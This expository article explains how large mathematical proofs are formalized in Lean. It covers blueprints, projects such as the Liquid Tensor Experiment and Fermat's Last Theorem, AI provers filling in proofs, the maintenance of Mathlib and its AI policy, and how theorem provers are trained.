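The team also gives the ratio as four to five formal lines for each line of text, which fits a printed page of 32 to 40 lines. Gonthier (2017) later called the formal proof "comparable in size and abstraction level" to the textbook one, which is generous for a factor of four or five. Counting all the code raises the figure considerably:

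150,000 ÷ 250 = 600 formal lines per page, or 15 to 19 for each line of text.

The higher figure exaggerates how much longer formal mathematics is, because the libraries cover material from other textbooks that the 250 pages rely on. But it is the better measure of how much the team had to write, since no suitable library existed when they began.

For the four color theorem, the ratio of formal lines to printed pages depends heavily on which text is counted. Gonthier's 60,000 lines come to about 1,400 per page of the 43-page article of 1997, but about 430 per page of Appel and Haken's 139 pages. The 1997 article is short partly because it leaves the case analysis to programs that it doesn't print and uses facts about flat maps that it doesn't prove. One contributor to *blow-up factor*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, also says that the ratio depends on what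 one counts, and blames missing libraries for much of the time that formalization takes.

Line counts are a poor guide to working time. Gonthier spent months on the check of millions of colorings and years on a few thousand lines about cutting and joining maps. In 2016 Mahboubi still described formalizing a proof as "immensely more time-consuming" than typing it up, and knew of no proof assistant whose library covered a graduate curriculum in pure mathematics.

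## What does a human-written blueprint contribute to a large formalization?

Large Lean projects usually work from a blueprint, as the Flyspeck team did with Hales's book. Many publish the blueprint as a website, using software that the mathematician Patrick Massot wrote for a project on turning spheres inside out. *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion* (Massot, van Doorn and Nash, 2022) describes the project and the software.

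The author of a blueprint writes ordinary mathematical text in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers, and adds a few commands to each definition and lemma. In a blueprint for Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, one entry could look like this:

```
\begin{lemma}
  \label{lem:prime-divisor}
  \uses{def:prime}
  \lean{exists_prime_divisor}
  \leanok
  Every natural number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.
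\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  Take the smallest divisor that is greater than 1.
\end{proof}
```

The `\uses` command lists what a lemma depends on, and `\lean` gives the name of the matching theorem in the Lean files. `\leanok` records that the formal statement exists, and a second `\leanok` inside the proof records that the formal proof is finished. The software uses these commands to build a graph with a node for every definition and lemma, and a web page that links each entry to the matching Lean code. Colors on the graph show volunteers which nodes are finished and which are ready to start.

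### Five nodes and four volunteers

The whole blueprint for Euclid's theorem might have five nodes.

| Node | Content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A number is prime if it is greater than 1 and only 1 and itself divide it | nothing |
| Lemma A | Every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor | the definition |
| Lemma B | Every number from 1 to n divides n! = 1 × 2 × … × n | nothing |
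| Lemma C | Only 1 divides both m and m + 1 | nothing |
| Theorem | For every n there is a prime greater than n | all of the above |

The proof of the theorem uses lemma A to pick a prime p that divides n! + 1. If p were at most n, then by lemma B it would also divide n!, and by lemma C it would be 1, which isn't prime. So p is greater than n.

Once the definition is in Lean, four people can work at the same time. Three each prove a lemma, and the fourth proves the theorem from the lemmas' statements, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. None of them needs to follow the others' progress, and the person proving lemma C doesn't need to know what a prime is.

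This only works if the blueprint's statements are right. Suppose the author leaves "greater than 1" out of lemma A. The lemma is now false, because 1 has no prime divisor, but the fourth volunteer can still derive the theorem from it, probably without noticing the error. The volunteer who took lemma A gets stuck. When the author restores the condition, the finished proof of the theorem stops compiling until someone adds a proof that n! + 1 is greater than 1.

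A true statement can also cause trouble. If lemma B covers only the numbers below n, it is easy to prove, but the theorem's proof then gives a prime that is at least n, which isn't enough. A mistake in the definition can spread further. If the definition lets 1 count as a prime, lemma A has a one-line proof, since 1 divides everything, and the problem appears only in the final theorem, where p = 1 no longer contradicts anything. These repairs take minutes, but in a real project dozens of nodes may depend on the faulty one, and the people who wrote them may have moved on. Massot (2025), in *The sphere eversion project*, lists the need for statements that are "100% correct and useful" among the obstacles his team faced.

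### What the planners had to invent

Peter Scholze, a mathematician in Bonn, challenged the Lean community in December 2020 to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The two were rebuilding parts of analysis on new foundations, called condensed mathematics, so that algebraic methods would work there. The theorem was the technical core of their treatment of the real numbers. Scholze thought it might be his most important so far, and its proof was hard to referee because it combined so many fields.

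The blueprint for this project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, grew out of Scholze's lecture notes, which Johan Commelin and Massot edited and expanded (Scholze 2023, *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*). Commelin led the formalization, and Adam Topaz wrote much of the algebra. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the finished proof on 14 July 2022, listed 18 people who worked on the formalization, and credited Scholze with continuous mathematical support.

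Preparing the plan changed the proof. Commelin found a simple, explicit construction to replace one whose existence depends on a difficult branch of topology, so the team didn't have to formalize that branch. Scholze wrote on Xena in June 2021 that he had also learned why his own argument worked. He hadn't understood why it had to move from the real numbers to a different number system. Formalizing that step took a good deal of convex geometry, and he realized that it turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) quotes him as saying that he had been unable to keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof.

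Massot's own project had a smaller team. In 1958 Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can be turned inside out smoothly if the surface may pass through itself but never crease. Massot, Floris van Doorn and Oliver Nash formalized a much more general theorem by Mikhail Gromov that implies Smale's. *On a formalization of Gromov's h-principle and Smale's sphere eversion theorem* (Nash, 2023) reports that three people worked on it part-time for about a year. The entry *The sphere eversion project* in Reservoir, an index of Lean code, dates the proof of the main theorem to 12 November 2022.

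Authors in this field often argue from pictures, so Massot's team had to work out statements that textbooks don't contain. Their proof uses loops that "surround" a point. The standard references require the point to be inside the smallest convex region that contains the loop. For a loop in the plane, the proof instead uses three points on the loop that form a triangle with the point strictly inside. These conditions differ for arbitrary sets of points. The center of a square is inside the region spanned by the four corners, but any three corners form a triangle with the center on its edge. The team used the triangle condition as the definition, so they didn't have to prove the two conditions equivalent.

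Massot's team also needed Gromov's theorem for whole families of maps. On paper, an author can remark that this only complicates the notation. The team found a way to deduce the family version from the version for a single map, and one step of the deduction was new as far as they know. By April 2022 they had finished the theorem for maps between flat spaces, apart from the step for families. In *Local theory*, Massot (2022) wrote that on paper the rest was "this local statement obviously implies the global statement". The rest took the team another seven months.

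The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project went much faster. The conjecture describes the structure of sets in which adding pairs of members gives unusually few different sums. Terence Tao and three colleagues proved it in November 2023, and on the 13th Tao was setting up a channel for the formalization on the Lean community's chat server. Volunteers finished the main theorem in about three weeks. Tao (2023) explained that he could write the blueprint before most of the Lean code, largely by borrowing from the paper, because the proof was short and elementary. He thought a larger project would need a sizeable group to write the blueprint while others formalized. The project went on to formalize consequences of the theorem and a later improvement by Jyun-Jie Liao, according to Reservoir's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*.

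Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem is one of the larger ones. He opened it to contributors in a talk on 30 April 2024, and its funding ends in September 2029, according to Reservoir's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Buzzard estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that the proof takes several thousand pages when written out in full. The main planning decision was which version of the proof to follow. Richard Taylor, who helped Andrew Wiles complete the original proof in the 1990s, put together a more modern one. He took into account what Buzzard told him would be easy or hard in Lean, according to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*.

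Even with Taylor's route, much of the blueprint remained to be written. An edition titled *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* warns that the notes don't contain "anywhere near a proof". In the first phase, until 2029, contributors assume many difficult theorems and build on them. According to Lean's website, they started with objects that number theorists use in current research so that the definitions would reach Mathlib early. Claude finished its own formal proof of the theorem in 2026, when Buzzard's funding had almost three years left.

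### When an AI system fills in the proofs

Alex Kontorovich designed the blueprint for one formalization of the prime number theorem, which says that there are about x / ln x primes up to a large number x. He told the Simons Foundation, for *From Trust to Verification* (2026), that software engineers with a few free hours on a weekend would each take a single goal. Workshop participants then finished the remaining goals in five eight-hour days.

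A stronger version of the theorem also limits how far the true count can be from the estimate. The start-up Math, Inc. gave this version to Gauss, its autoformalization system. *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) reports that the work took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Lean. On its project page, Math, Inc. says that Gauss wrote most of the statements and proofs, with "targeted human scaffolding" and human review of the key lemmas and strategies. The quoted phrase could mean anything from a few hints to a detailed plan.

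The human contribution is clearer in the case of sphere packing. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than one called E₈, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, about 25 per cent. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began to formalize the proof in March 2024. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. By February 2026 their group had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions of a packing and its density, the statement of the main theorem and much of the supporting theory. Gauss then completed the proof in five days, bringing the total to 80,000 lines.

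Some of the group's decisions had more to do with Lean than with sphere packing. Viazovska's proof uses integrals along paths in the complex plane, and for the functions involved any sensible path between two endpoints gives the same answer, so on paper she didn't have to specify one. Mathlib had a proof of this fact only for rectangles, so the group defined the integrals along the sides of rectangles. One step needed a path of a different shape, which touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined. Gauss formalized that step, which the group hadn't yet done. Gauss also proved a general result that the blueprint included as a natural extension but the main theorem didn't need, which suggests it was working from the blueprint. The group was still investigating how closely the rest of Gauss's code follows the blueprint.

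Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* that Gauss's success rested on almost two years of creative work, scaffolding and planning, mostly by early-career researchers. The group hadn't expected to lose the last part of the job to Gauss. Hariharan told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that they had set some of it aside for an undergraduate's thesis.

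At Axiom Math, another company, people and software divided the work this way from the start. Aanegola, Alfarano and Charton describe the project in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. The team first wrote a blueprint that gave a precise statement for each entry and listed the earlier results it used. The resulting dependency graph determined the order of work. The company's system, AxiomProver, wrote the Lean proofs, and the team reviewed the code and organized it into a library.

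Math, Inc. has also tried formalizing a proof without a human-written blueprint. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the paper in which Viazovska and four colleagues adapted her method to 24 dimensions, and that the system turned it into around 120,000 lines of Lean. If his account is complete, a human-written blueprint is no longer necessary for a proof of this size, at least when a careful paper exists. But the paper is still a human plan, though a less detailed one, and Gauss had just formalized the eight-dimensional proof, which uses the same method.

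### Knowing the mathematics and choosing the interfaces

Planning a formalization takes two skills that the same person doesn't always have. One is knowing the mathematics well enough to break the theorem into true statements that together prove it. The other is choosing the interfaces, meaning the definitions and lemmas through which one part of the project uses another. In a post quoted on John D. Cook's blog, Tao observes that a blueprint lets different people do these jobs, so mathematicians who understand the whole argument can write the plan without knowing Lean, and Lean experts can choose good definitions without knowing the field.

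Massot and colleagues give a small example of an interface. A library can state in two ways that addition is continuous. One lemma treats addition as a function of a pair of numbers and states that this function is continuous. The other states that if f and g are continuous, so is f + g. The two are mathematically equivalent, but the obvious short proof that x + 3 is continuous works with the second lemma, while with the first Lean rejects it unless the author spells out more detail. The difference matters a great deal to someone who uses such a lemma hundreds of times.

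Commelin and Topaz describe a larger example from the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Scholze's theorem states that certain Ext groups are zero. Commelin and Topaz recommend starting a concept like Ext with a `sorry` in place of its definition and a short list of properties that any correct definition must have. Other contributors can use these properties at once, and they can't depend on the details of a definition that hasn't been written. At one point the team found that it needed a more general definition of Ext than the working one it had. Changing the definition could break only the proofs that relied on how the old one worked, and Lean identified those.

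AI systems have made the most progress on the mathematics itself. Gauss can fill in the proofs of a blueprint's nodes, and in the 24-dimensional case it apparently worked out the intermediate statements as well. There is less evidence that AI systems can choose interfaces. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss had introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas for using them, and had repeated the same pattern where a person would have written one general lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and elsewhere it proved 4 = 2 + 2 from scratch. Later in the year, *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reported a similar mismatch for AI agents more generally.

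All of this matters to anyone who wants to build on the result, though not to someone who only wants to know that a theorem is true. Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, ranks formalizations by how reusable they are and puts a "bare proof" at the bottom, because its parts are hard to move into a shared library. Avigad points out that nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. Hariharan's group wanted to understand it better and produce material others could use, and for that purpose most of the work came after Gauss had finished. One round of compression cut the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000, which Hariharan and colleagues found harder than generating the proof. They are still rewriting the code to meet Mathlib's standards.

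## Who builds and maintains the library that formal proofs rest on?

Lean can check a proof that uses no library, but almost nobody works that way. Gauss's sphere-packing proof and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem both build on Mathlib, which hundreds of people have written since 2017. That summer, Lean's developers moved much of the core library out of the main system, and Mathlib started from that code. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, led the project at first. Mathlib grew from 15,000 lines to 140,000 in two years, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019).

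The table shows the growth since then. Its later rows draw on Brasca's *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022), *Growing Mathlib* (2025) by Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, and two talks by Michael Rothgang, a Mathlib maintainer in Bonn: *Growing mathlib* and *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which only maintainers can accept.

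| Date | Lines of code | Contributors | Maintainers | Open pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 140,000 | 73 | 11 | – |
| 2022 | about 1 million | – | – | more than 500 |
| August to October 2025 | 1.9 million | 650 | 26 | 1,500 to 2,000 |
| August 2026 | over 2 million | 770 | 28 | – |

Line counts depend on which files one includes, as Mathlib's contributors found when they discussed the two-million mark. By Rothgang's count, Mathlib had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, though Lean generated many of these automatically. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is larger, at 4.8 million lines, and so is the library of the Polish system Mizar, at 3.7 million. About half of the Archive's articles are about algorithms. Mathlib's maintainers put most of their effort into keeping it a single library, in which a number theorist and a geometer use the same definitions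 and can combine their results.

### Limits without 125 lemmas

In a calculus limit, the input x can approach a number a from both sides, only from below, or only from above, or it can go to +∞ or −∞. The output can behave in the same five ways. For example, 1/x goes to +∞ as x approaches 0 from above. Each combination has its own textbook definition, so there are 25 definitions.

Mathematicians also combine limits. If f(x) approaches b as x approaches a, and g(y) grows toward +∞ as y approaches b, then g(f(x)) grows toward +∞ as x approaches a. There are five possibilities for each of x, f(x) and g(f(x)), so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 lemmas like this one. An author on paper proves one and writes that the others are similar, but in Lean somebody would have to state, prove and name all 125.

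Mathlib avoids this with filters, which the French mathematician Henri Cartan introduced in 1937. A filter is a collection of sets. The filter for "x approaches a" consists of all sets that contain every number within some distance δ of a. For approaching a from below, the sets must contain every number between a − δ and a, for some δ. For +∞, they must contain every number beyond some bound M. In general, a collection is a filter if it includes the whole space, every set that has one of its members as a subset, and the overlap of any two of its members.

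A single definition then covers all 25 cases. A function f tends from a filter F to a filter G if, for every set S in G, the inputs that f sends into S form a set in F. When F is the filter for approaching a and G is the filter for approaching b, taking S to be the numbers within ε of b gives the textbook definition, which requires some δ such that f(x) is within ε of b whenever x is within δ of a.

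One lemma also replaces the 125. Suppose f tends from F to G and g tends from G to H, and take any set S in H. The inputs that g sends into S form a set T, which is in G. The inputs that f sends into T therefore form a set in F, and these are exactly the inputs that f followed by g sends into S. In Lean, leaving out the lines that introduce the variables, the definition and the lemma look like this:

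```
def Tends (f : α → β) (F : Filter α) (G : Filter β) : Prop :=
  ∀ S ∈ G, f ⁻¹' S ∈ F

theorem Tends.comp (hf : Tends f F G) (hg : Tends g G H) :
    Tends (g ∘ f) F H :=
  fun S hS => hf (g ⁻¹' S) (hg S hS)
```

The notation `f ⁻¹' S` means the inputs that f sends into S. Mathlib's version is named `Tendsto` and is worded slightly differently.

Textbooks usually exclude x = a when x approaches a, but the filter above includes it. Excluding it gives a sixth way to approach a point, which would raise the totals to 36 definitions and 216 lemmas. In Mathlib, this requires only one more filter and no new lemma. Mathlib also has filters for limits of sequences and for statements that hold everywhere except on a set of measure zero. But a newcomer has to learn what a filter is before stating that 1/n tends to 0.

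Mathlib's contributors favor generality throughout the library. Rothgang points out that it has no separate definition of a vector space. It defines modules, whose scalars can be, for instance, whole numbers, and a vector space is a module whose scalars form a field. Its definition of a manifold is more general than any textbook's. The Lean community's *Mathlib's values* explains that contributors also try to assume as little as possible in each theorem, because people may use it many times. Some of this generality comes from conventions like 1/0 = 0. Mathlib gives a function that has no integral the integral 0, so some theorems about integrals don't need to assume that the integral exists.

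People often take a long time to find a good definition. According to *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, they test candidates by formalizing standard theorems about them and discard the candidates that are awkward to use.

### The hierarchy of structures

When someone applies a theorem about groups to the integers, Lean has to establish that the integers form a group under addition. Mathlib's contributors record such facts as instances of typeclasses, which are labels such as "group" or "field" that carry the properties they imply. Lean searches these records automatically, often many times in a single proof.

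The arrangement of the labels affects how long this search takes. Mathlib used to have one label for a commutative monoid (a set with a commutative operation and a neutral element, like multiplication and 1) with a compatible order. It had separate labels for the cases where the order is linear (any two elements can be compared), where the elements have inverses, and where both hold. With m kinds of algebraic structure and n kinds of order, this design needs up to m × n labels. When Lean only needed to check that some multiplication was commutative, it also searched the ordered structures. A failed search takes longest, because Lean stops only after trying everything.

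Yuyang Zhao replaced the combined labels with separate ones for the algebraic structure and the order, and another to record that the two are compatible. Baanen and colleagues report that Lean then spent 20 per cent less time on these searches and Mathlib compiled 6 per cent faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to how Lean recognizes functions that preserve structure, which reduced the number of instructions needed to build Mathlib by 19 per cent.

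The old design was reasonable when people chose it because it kept statements short. Its slowness became a problem only when Mathlib moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Someone therefore has to keep reconsidering decisions that were once right, and changing one of them can affect thousands of files.

### Keeping two million lines working

Mathlib has 285,000 theorems, so it uses strict naming rules to make them easier to find. Someone who knows the rules can often guess a theorem's name. For example, the theorem that a / a = 1 is called `div_self`. People can also search by a formula's shape with Loogle, or in ordinary English with Leansearch. These methods don't help much if a result exists only in a more general form than the reader expects, so Rothgang advises people who can't find a statement about metric spaces to look for one about topological spaces.

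Renaming a theorem in Mathlib would break every project that uses it, so contributors keep the old name for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. They do the same for files. Without this help, people working on large projects outside Mathlib would fall behind its changes and could be unable to contribute their results later.

Programs called linters catch many small problems before a person looks at the code. Baanen and colleagues count 36 that examine code as the author writes it, 26 of them defined in Mathlib, and 17 that examine the finished library. Some enforce formatting, and others look for proofs that are likely to break. A common cause of breakage is a step using `simp`, a tactic that simplifies a goal with whatever lemmas the library offers, followed by a step that needs the goal in one exact form. If somebody later adds a lemma, `simp` may simplify the goal further,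 and the next step fails. Another linter, still a prototype, warns about subtraction of natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0.

Between 2021 and 2023, the community translated about a million lines of Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in effect a different language. A program by Carneiro produced a first draft, and volunteers repaired about a dozen files a day over ten months. They worked quickly and left more than 5,000 comments marking where they had used workarounds. In early 2025 Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with over two thirds of these, and about 1,500 remained that August.

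Software engineers call such postponed work technical debt. A script counts the known items in Mathlib each week and posts the totals on the chat server. One weakness, Baanen and colleagues note, is that contributors tend to work on the debt the script counts. The community keeps a separate list of problems that are harder to count, such as directories whose arrangement no longer makes sense.

### From proposal to merge

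The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* advises people to discuss an idea on the chat server first and to submit it in small pieces. Once someone opens a pull request, automated tests compile the code and reject any `sorry` or extra axiom. Anybody may then review it. A group of experienced reviewers can recommend it to the maintainers, who alone can give final approval. A program then tests the change together with the current library and merges it. Baanen and colleagues compare reviewers to journal referees and maintainers to editors. Reviewers had recommended about a third of the pull requests merged in the year before that paper.

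Because Lean has already checked the proofs, reviewers focus on other questions, such as whether a theorem is general enough, whether the library already contains it, and whether a new definition will be convenient. Through review, newcomers also learn to write for Mathlib, and experienced contributors share what they know about its design. Rothgang adds that review is also meant to stop malicious code.

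Mathlib does not accept all correct mathematics. The community asks whether mathematics departments teach or study the material, and whether any maintainer is interested in it, since without one nobody will be able to look after it. People who work in other areas can publish their own libraries that build on Mathlib, and one such library covers combinatorial game theory.

According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*, maintainers usually have research-level knowledge of some field. Existing maintainers invite new ones for renewable two-year terms. Of the 28 listed maintainers, 18 give only a university or public research institute as their employer. Five work for the Mathlib Initiative, three for the Lean FRO, one for Google DeepMind and one for Harmonic, a company that builds theorem-proving systems. Most of the academics maintain the library alongside teaching and supervision.

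The maintainers' time limits how fast Mathlib can grow. The Mathlib Initiative's roadmap calls the review queue "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth" and puts the backlog at about 300 pull requests. Brasca counted about 160 awaiting review in 2022. If the two counts measure the same thing, the queue roughly doubled in three years, as did the library. The number of open pull requests more than tripled, though many of those are waiting for their authors or for another change. Between October 2025 and August 2026, the number of theorems rose by 24 per cent and the number of reviewers, including maintainers, by 13 per cent, from 53 to 60.

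Until recently almost nobody had a paid job maintaining Mathlib. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, announced a donation of 10 million dollars to the Lean FRO and Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. Mathlib's share paid for the Mathlib Initiative, which launched that September, according to Lean's history page. Commelin directs the initiative, and Oliver Nash, one of its managers, described it as a group of people whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. It aimed to be answering 90 per cent of review rounds within a week by September 2026. Having a paid staff makes Mathlib less dependent on people's spare time but more dependent on one donor.

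### The policy on AI-written code

Mathlib's contributors may use AI, but they must disclose it, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also understand everything they submit and be able to vouch for it. Rothgang adds that nobody may use AI to write comments on the chat server or on a pull request. He said further policy changes were under discussion in August 2026.

The reasons for the policy concern code quality and maintainers' time far more than the validity of the proofs. The Lean community's guide said that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". When contributors submit such code without understanding it, the guide explained, the work falls to maintainers, who spend more effort on it than the contribution is worth. Rothgang worries that even well-meant submissions could burn reviewers out. The guide also mentions ethical,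 ecological and legal concerns, and notes that contributors disagree strongly about these.

In February 2026, Commelin replied to a user who had asked why people weren't reviewing his AI-written code. Speaking for himself, he said that such code was too easy to generate for anyone to owe it a review, and that he saw no point in risking the library's quality by adopting large amounts of untested code. The argument about effort would apply even if AI-written code became good, because people would still have to find out which of it was good. The argument about quality could stop applying as the code improves. Mitchell Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the quality of AI-written Lean has improved "dramatically" since February. He uses these systems regularly in his research, but he took up Lean only in 2025 and isn't a Mathlib maintainer.

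### A library written by machines

People have already begun to build libraries under different rules. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, describes Morrison and Commelin's proposal to collect AI-generated results in a separate, "merely true" library. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are now incubating Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write all the code. Mathematicians write roadmaps that set out which areas to formalize and in what order, and other people review the roadmaps. AI agents take items from them, write the definitions and proofs, and submit pull requests, which AI reviewers judge against criteria that people write and revise.

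The criteria cover much of what a Mathlib reviewer looks at, including generality, naming, placement, reuse and the design of definitions. Reviewers must also look for statements that don't mean what they should, statements that are vacuously true, and proofs that only move a difficulty elsewhere. A pull request may add at most 3,000 lines, far more than the 100 to 200 that Rothgang recommends to Mathlib newcomers.

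Tau Ceti has grown quickly. According to Xena, by November 2026 its statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, imported more than 250,000 lines of the library. In late August Reservoir listed nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti, but these included two versions of Hex, an algebra library from the Lean FRO, and the FRO's own benchmark, so the count is weak evidence that outsiders find the library useful.

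Tau Ceti imports Mathlib, follows its design decisions, and updates to a recent version as often as every hour, with AI agents repairing what breaks. The agents therefore work within an architecture that people chose, and can copy the results of years of trial and error. Tau Ceti's developers describe curating and clarifying mathematics as human activities and leave these to Mathlib. They don't intend to send Tau Ceti's contents to Mathlib, although Mathlib's contributors may adapt them.

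### Would a machine need a tidy library?

A skeptic about human curation could argue that tidiness helps only human readers. Later theorems in Lean don't depend on how someone proved the earlier ones. An AI agent can search through ten versions of the same lemma and repair a thousand broken proofs overnight. If people no longer read the code, they lose little by letting it become ugly. One contributor to the Lean community's chat server proposed a thought experiment in which AI agents fill a copy of Mathlib with needless definitions and proofs ten times as long as an expert's, and maintain the copy themselves. He asked how such a library would collapse, if at all.

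This argument works better for proofs than for definitions. The kernel catches a faulty proof but not a faulty definition, and every theorem that uses the definition inherits the mistake. Tau Ceti's developers call definitions that AI systems formalize "a priori, untrustworthy". They hope to establish trust gradually by proving many theorems about each definition, since a wrong one should eventually make some expected theorem impossible to prove. They are also working on tools to help people audit definitions. People have done little of this auditing so far. Buzzard trusts Mathlib's definitions because experts have checked them, but he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions behind Tau Ceti's most ambitious statement.

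Duplicate definitions also make results harder to reuse, because a theorem about one version doesn't apply to the other until someone proves that the two agree. For the two definitions of even numbers, 2k and r + r, the proof takes one line, but for an elaborate geometric object it can be a project in itself. Lean Pool, an archive of separate projects, allows conflicting definitions despite this drawback. Tau Ceti's developers want a coherent library, so they include reuse among the review criteria.

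A bloated library is also slower for machines to use. Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem are roughly six times the size of Mathlib, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the proof as "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". About 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate. Anyone who wants to use one of its 29,511 theorems has to work with code that Buzzard's computer couldn't compile. AI agents use more computing power to search such code, and their users pay for it. Zhao's change to the hierarchy made Mathlib faster for both people and programs.

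There is some evidence that AI systems can clean up code as well as produce it. In AINTLIB, a number-theory library, one Claude agent writes tasks and reviews generalizations, while others tidy proofs, generalize theorems or split long proofs into parts. According to Taylor, the mathematician David Muñoz-Lahoz created a library for his field, Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, with AI help and had its core theory in place within two months. More than a dozen people in the field have since had their own papers checked in Lean. But Muñoz-Lahoz maintains the library himself, and he had already formalized a fundamental theorem of the subject as a hobby.

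None of these projects measures how good the AI reviewers are. Tau Ceti's developers have prototypes that use human and AI judges to compare reviews, which could eventually show whether AI reviewers catch the same problems as Mathlib's reviewers. A harder test would be to give AI agents a decision like Zhao's, where a design that worked for years has become too slow and its replacement has to suit the whole library. As long as Tau Ceti follows Mathlib, people make those decisions for it.

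## Do theorem-proving systems still need human proofs to learn from?

AI developers have long used proofs from Mathlib to teach models to write Lean, but Mathlib is small by the standards of machine learning. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) counted 238 million tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data they took from it. Their model had already been trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, about 500 times as much. They argued that a shortage of formal proofs was holding theorem provers back, and had the model write millions more.

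People contribute to training in four ways. They write formal proofs, which show a model what tactic to use for a given goal. They write ordinary mathematics in papers, textbooks and online forums, which can teach a model facts and methods. They pose problems. They also build the checker, which determines whether an attempt succeeds, and its library, which supplies lemmas the attempt can use. A system may need no new formal proofs from people and still depend heavily on the other three contributions.

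### The training loop

Most provers improve through a loop called expert iteration. The developers first train a model on existing formal proofs so that it can write valid tactics. They then give it a long list of formal statements without proofs. The model tries to prove each one, often several times, and the checker tests every attempt. The developers add the accepted proofs to the training data and retrain. The new model proves some statements that the old one couldn't, and these proofs go into the next round.

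Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran this loop on about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib. The model had already been trained on human proofs of these theorems, but it still learned from its own proofs. It proved 67.8 per cent of the theorems in the first round and 76.0 per cent in the ninth, and the average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. On Mathlib theorems outside the training set, its single-attempt success rate rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent.

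By the ninth round, machine-written material made up more than 90 per cent of the training data, but the model still relied on human proofs. The team started every round from the same model, which had learned from Mathlib's human proofs, and mixed those proofs into the new data as well because this improved the results.

### Why the statements need to be the right difficulty

The loop learns almost entirely from success. Polu and colleagues discarded any search that failed to find a proof. How many searches succeed depends on how hard the statements are for the current model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts per statement, this gives:

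1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7 per cent, if p is 1 per cent

1 − 0.9999⁸ ≈ 0.08 per cent, if p is 0.01 per cent

With eight attempts per statement, a set of 100,000 statements would yield about 7,700 new proofs if the model has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, but only about 80 if the chance is 0.01 per cent. Getting 7,700 proofs from the harder set would take about 800 attempts per statement, or a hundred times as much computing. Statements that the model always proves don't teach it much either.

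Extra attempts also help less as their number grows. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) measured this for GPT-f, an early prover from OpenAI. Doubling the attempts per theorem from 2 to 4 raised the share of theorems proved by 4.4 percentage points, while doubling them from 16 to 32 raised it by 2.5.

A prover that learns from a fixed list of statements can get stuck when the remaining ones are too hard. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves avoid this problem because their opponent improves at the same rate as they do. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a list containing 100 theorems from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A prover could learn to prove all 100 theorems, but it would then stop improving, because no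 small improvement would bring Goldbach's conjecture within reach.

Polu and colleagues tested whether statements of graded difficulty would help. They wrote a program that combines well-known inequalities into new ones, with a difficulty level from 0 to 6 that depends on how deeply it nests them. It produced 800 statements at each level. They gave the model 100 proofs at level 1 and none at higher levels. Over repeated rounds of attempting proofs and retraining, the model proved only six of the 800 statements at level 6, but a version that kept making attempts without retraining proved none.

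The team also wrote formal statements, without proofs, for 327 problems, mostly from two textbooks for school competitions. The loop eventually proved 100 of them. To see whether this practice carried over, they tested the model on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition and course problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. The model proved 33.6 per cent of the test problems before the loop, 35.2 per cent after practicing on Mathlib alone, and 36.6 per cent when the practice also included the inequalities and textbook problems. The extra statements added 1.4 points, which is modest support for the idea. Polu and colleagues suspected that their 327 problems left too many gaps in difficulty.

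Developers now often have software choose the statements for a model to try to prove. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover built at Charles University in Prague. The software picks a statement less often once the model has proved it several times in a row or repeatedly failed to prove it, so most of the effort goes into statements near the limit of the model's ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a similar scheme.

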